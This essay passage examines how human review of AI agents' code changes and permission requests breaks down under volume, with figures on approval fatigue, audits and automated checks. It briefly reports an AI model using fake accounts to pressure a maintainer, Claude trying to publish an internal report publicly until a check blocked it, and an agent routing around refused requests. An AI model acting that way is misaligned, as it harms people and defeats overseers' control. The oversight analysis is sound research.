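AI reviewers agree with each other far more than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues found an overlap of 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers and only 3.1% between pairs of human reviewers. They also report that one human reviewer raises about a quarter of the points another does, which seems to contradict the 3.1%. But the 3.1% is probably a share of all possible pairs of individual criticisms. Two reviews with nine criticisms each contain 81 possible pairs, so if a quarter of the points match, only about 3% of the pairs do.

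The AI reviews were shorter, with about four criticisms each, which raises their overlap on this measure. If AI reviewers matched each other only as often as people do, the figure would be about 6%, so length explains less than half of the gap.

This is only indirect evidence about what AI readers miss, but readers who keep choosing the same points probably also keep passing over the same ones. Suppose each AI reader misses 10% of the significant comments on a docket. If their errors were independent, three readers would all miss only 0.1% of those comments. But if 8% of significant comments are of a kind that every model overlooks, such as those that depend on a scanned map, the three together would still miss about 8%, only slightly fewer than one reader would miss alone.

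Ascher recommends asking a model the same question more than once and trusting the answer more if the model repeats it. Repetition catches random slips but not mistakes the model makes every time. Using models from different companies may not help enough, since the three in Kim's study came from three companies. Adding one AI reader to a group of people is more useful, because about 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues no human reviewer had mentioned.

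Senders can also write submissions to influence an AI reader. Some AAAI respondents feared that authors would start tailoring papers to the AI instead of aiming for scientific quality. If many offices use the same model, anything that influences it in one office will probably work in the others, and a second copy of the model won't protect against it. Officials therefore need to read some submissions before seeing the AI's assessment.

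### How much human work remains

AI can reduce the hours of human attention a docket needs. At five minutes each, reading all 44,821 comments on the digital asset rule would take 3,735 hours. If AI ranked the comments and staff read only the top 5,000 plus a random 1,000 of the rest, the reading would take 500 hours.

Nearly all of that saving comes from the 38,821 comments that nobody opens. If the agency wants a person to read every comment, AI saves much less. The premise that capacity grows slowly is therefore weak for sorting comments and finding passages, where staff can correct most mistakes with little effort. It is still fairly strong for work where somebody has to vouch for the result.

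Checking AI output also takes human time. If an expert needs nine and a half minutes to check each criticism, an AI review with four criticisms would take about 40 minutes. Checking one such review for each of the 22,977 AAAI papers would take over 15,000 hours, and the real AAAI reviews were probably longer. Ascher therefore argues that an agency should produce no more AI output than its staff can check.

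Officials still have to decide which objections are significant, check whether unfamiliar claims are true, and change the rule or explain why not. They also have to look for what the AI missed. This work requires people who know the subject, but Ascher notes that the US government is turning to AI while cutting its workforce. If AI halves the human time each comment needs and the agency then halves its staff, each remaining official has the same workload as before.

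## What these cases imply for human review of AI systems

Engineers who check the work of AI agents also have a review queue. An agent can, for example, find a bug, fix it and test the fix. It can produce code changes, requests for permission to act and reports on what it has done faster than people can read them.

AI companies rely on agents more than almost anyone. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at the company in September 2026, according to an October securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In May the share was more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

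Google DeepMind's figures sound more reassuring. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, concludes that AI has not significantly sped up Google's AI research from end to end and that people remain involved.

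The two percentages measure different things, and the same change could count toward both if an engineer told an agent what to write and the agent wrote it. Neither measures whether anyone read the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can supervise and approve an agent's work without understanding it. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

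### Code review under a growing load

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged. The data cover 196,212 changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

The company reached its target after ten months. By then it had 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews covered about 19% of changes at first and 84% by the end.

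The raw numbers changed more than the percentages. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to about 99, while the number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have kept up their careful reviewing and handled the extra changes by clicking "approve", which is the pattern nominal review would leave in a company's records.

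Changes that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The comparison controls for the author, the month and the size of the change, but it measures elapsed time rather than time spent reviewing, so the delay could come from waiting as well as from harder reviewing.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against the idea that lighter review quickly leads to disaster. But these measures miss defects nobody has noticed, and He and colleagues warn that the company may have applied its AI label mostly to safer changes.

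Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 2,100 open-source code repositories, most of them from AI developers. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% on the rest, while the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or up to 30% more, on nearly three times as much code. This estimate is rough because the figures cover somewhat different sets of changes.

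Comments fell nearly as far on changes without signs of AI use, so extra trust in AI probably isn't the main explanation. Some of those changes may have involved AI that the researchers couldn't detect. AI tools may also now fix small mistakes before a reviewer sees them, leaving less to comment on. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns of an error in the other direction, since bot comments can make a change look carefully reviewed. Both studies avoided this by counting only people's comments.

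The least-reviewed changes came from 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 in a single quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these, compared with about half in early 2024. (In projects that were active throughout, the share was about 40%.)

In a survey described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of respondents called low-effort AI-written changes from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one. Some reviewers have adapted by changing what they look for. At the multinational company studied in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said their reviews now concentrated on whether the design was sound and whether the change did what its author intended. This is a sensible use of limited time if something else catches the smaller mistakes.

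### How often people approve an agent's actions

Many agents ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) describes how much commercial agents rely on these prompts.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about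 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had let through, so using both would have raised the total only to 943 (89.6%). The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 5% of those the check missed, which suggests that they mostly noticed the obvious ones.

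People might take more care with their own files than with a vendor's test project. The check's score is also hard to interpret because a check that blocked everything would score 100%, and the article doesn't give the rate of false alarms. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agents run longer without interruption. Even if real users caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, though, they would still miss most of them.

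*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that if attention wears out like this, asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. Suppose one of the 300 commands in a session is dangerous. If a tool asks about all 300, the user is certain to see the dangerous one, but will probably be tired by then. If it asks about only five, the user stays fresh, but there is only a 60% chance that the dangerous one is among them. With the testers' catch rates of 5% when tired and 17% when fresh, the first tool stops the dangerous command 5% of the time and the second about 10%.

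Prompts can also fail because they don't tell the user enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files. (At least six reports involved both.)

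### How an operator's queue differs from a public one

An agency can't refuse public comments just because its staff are busy, but an AI agent has no right to submit anything. The company or person running the agent can pause it, run fewer copies or give it different work. Slow growth in review capacity is less of a constraint when they can reduce the agent's output to match.

However, the operator usually gains from the volume. An agency that receives a million form letters would be happy with fewer, whereas the company studied by He and colleagues had asked for more changes. The overload argument's fourth premise, that senders gain from sending more, thus applies to the organisation that does the reviewing. Overload is therefore easier to fix than in a public queue, but also easier to tolerate.

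An operator can also record which agent, model version and instructions produced each item, which no agency can find out about a letter. But operators can do this only for their own agents, and open-source maintainers also receive changes from strangers' agents. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

A public comment that nobody reads leaves the draft rule unchanged, but a code change that a reviewer approves without reading goes into the product, and an approved command runs at once. Officials mostly look for the rare comment that could improve or stop a rule, while people who review agents mostly look for the rare harmful item, and a single one may be enough to do damage.

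Later review can't undo some of the damage. A court can send a faulty rule back to the agency, but a customer list can't be made private again once strangers have copied it. In an incident that Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked the attempt. Without that check, a reviewer who read the log the next morning would have been too late to prevent publication.

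Finally, many of an operator's items may come from one model. Copies of that model could make the same mistake in 2,000 code changes, whereas ten thousand commenters tend to make different mistakes. Shared mistakes make the worst days worse, but they can also be easier to find, because reviewers have another chance to notice the mistake each time it appears.

### Which countermeasures carry over

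**Grouping duplicates** is riskier for permission requests than for letters, because the same command can do different things each time it runs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine every time, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains that day. Users group requests anyway, by telling the agent to stop asking about a type of command. As of June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule, and many of the rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to allowing nearly everything. Grouping works better after the agent has acted, because once a reviewer has found a fault in one change, software can search all the others for it.

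**Identity checks** become easy inside a company because the operator can reliably label everything its agents produce. Reviewers still have to read just as much, but the labels help trace faults. If a bad change came from a particular model version, the operator can stop that version and check its other work. Open-source projects can't count on such labels. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in only 17% of changes, which they treat as a minimum.

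**Limiting the inflow** carries over best to AI systems, because it infringes nobody's right to be heard. If reviewers have 200 hours a day and a proper review takes half an hour, they can handle 400 changes a day, and the operator can stop its agents there. A cap on unreviewed changes, like curl's limit on open pull requests, would do this automatically. When arXiv capped submissions, honest authors had to hold back good papers. An agent has no career to protect, so the loss from holding back good changes falls on the operator, who can weigh it against the risk.

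Operators can also reduce the number of actions that need approval, for example by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can work freely but can't affect anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. A session with 300 prompts would then have 48, just below the point at which the testers' catch rate had fallen to 5%. A sandbox protects people only if somebody has configured it correctly, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious to maintain.

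Another way is to ask for approval of a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. The difference suggests that people read the plans, though it doesn't prove that they spot more dangers in them, since some of the rejections are surely matters of taste. An agent can also depart from an approved plan, and refusing a single step may not stop it. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent kept trying other routes, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the intended limit.

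**Removing the reward** for volume is entirely within the operator's control. A company can stop treating the number of merged changes as a measure of success. It can also, as He and colleagues recommend, set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes may go in without human review.

**Reading by machine** carries over well for dangers that someone can describe in advance, such as deleting a database. Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, but the two results agree. Faults that nobody has described are harder to catch, because a checking model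 that shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the code may miss the same mistakes. Automated reviewers can also give people more to read. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites studies in which they increased the number of comments without making reviews faster.

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, which is reasonable if such changes are few. The testers' performance suggests that a person who has just approved 50 routine commands is in a poor position to judge the 51st, so operators should probably give dangerous decisions to someone who hasn't spent the day approving routine ones.

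Operators, unlike agencies, can also dictate the form of the submission. Ma proposes that scientific papers come with a "blueprint", a map that lists each claim and links it to its evidence and assumptions. The author does the work once, and every reviewer can then check a single link without reconstructing the whole argument. Busy scientists may resist the extra work, but an operator can require it of its agents. Each report could state what the agent changed, which test supports each claim and which steps are irreversible. This lowers the time a proper review takes, *t* in the load formula. Reviewers would still have to check some of the links, because a model can produce a well-organized blueprint for a bad argument.

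### Auditing one change in twenty

Random sampling, which suits counting false names on comments, works badly for catching rare disasters. Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 code changes a day, one in 10,000 is seriously harmful, and auditors examine a random 5%. A harmful change then occurs every five days on average. The auditors examine 100 changes a day, so even if they recognise every harmful change they see, they find one only about once in 100 days. By then, about 19 others have gone through. At half an hour per change, finding that one takes about 5,000 hours.

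The table shows how many random audits are needed for a 99% chance of finding at least one example of a fault. The first two rows use figures from Bodkin and colleagues, and the others extend their method.

| Share of changes with the fault | Audits needed | Time at 100 audits a day |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17 | Less than a day |
| 5% | 90 | Less than a day |
| 1% | 459 | Under five days |
| 0.01% | About 46,000 | About 15 months |

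During those 15 months, about 92 harmful changes would occur.

Choosing what to audit by risk works much better. Suppose an automated check picks out the 80 riskiest changes each day, and these include 70% of the harmful ones. Auditors who read those 80 plus a random 20 of the rest would find a harmful change about once a week with the same effort. But the 20 random audits would find one of the other 30% only about once in 1,600 days, so if agents began to make a new kind of harmful change that the check didn't recognise, the auditors could go years without finding out. To test the check, the company would have to plant harmful changes and count how many the check catches, much as Anthropic's vendor planted dangerous commands.

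These calculations assume that harmful changes are scattered at random. If a faulty model version made 20 harmful changes in one day, auditors examining 5% of that day's changes would have about a 64% chance of catching at least one. They could then stop the agents and search for the rest.

Sampling can also show whether people still understand what their agents are building. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for companies that develop the most advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of work, call in the people responsible at short notice, and ask how it works, why its designers made the main choices and how it can fail. The staff could use AI to find and display files but not to answer the questions. Somebody present would have to be able to explain each important aspect. If nobody could explain one, the company would have to hold back any release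 that depended on the work until someone had learned it.

Random audits could work well for detecting a loss of understanding because the loss would probably be widespread. If staff couldn't explain a quarter of their projects, 17 random audits would almost certainly find at least one of those projects. Nobody has yet tried the scheme at one of these companies. Its auditors would also need to be independent enough to delay a release that the company badly wants.

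### Whether the comparison misleads

Naito's version of the overload argument excludes much of this work. It covers only fields where anyone can submit and no mechanical check can establish that a submission is correct. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a hospital's own staff, for example, because the hospital controls its caseload. By the same reasoning, the argument doesn't cover a company's own agents.

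Software also has protections that a comment docket lacks. Automated tests can run on every change, however many there are. A team can release a change to 1% of its users, watch for errors and withdraw it. Agents also mostly do what reviewers ask, such as splitting a large change into ten small ones or explaining the same line five times. An official can't ask as much of 9,000 anglers. On this view, human review is one safeguard among several, and a company can do less of it without much harm. The rate of undone changes stayed steady at the company in He's study, which is consistent with this view.

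These points justify leaving many small, well-tested and reversible changes to automated checks. They are weaker for other changes. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and if an agent writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both. Withdrawing a change doesn't restore deleted data. Bodkin and colleagues add that a flaw in the code used to train an AI model can end up in the model, where it may go undetected, and removing it would mean retraining the model.

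A cooperative agent can still be wrong, and its reliability varies from task to task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. Operators can use figures like these to decide where to put their reviewers.

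Better models will make fewer errors per change, but Naito points out that the number of errors can still grow. If the error rate halves while the number of changes triples, the number of errors rises by half. Whether that matters depends on how serious the errors are. A company can tolerate more misaligned buttons, but probably not more leaked customer records.

The strongest disanalogy is that operators can slow their own agents, but this helps only if they do it. The company in He's study could have done so at any time. It had good reasons not to, since output had doubled and nothing had visibly gone wrong. But it judged its success by counting merged changes, whether or not anybody had read them.
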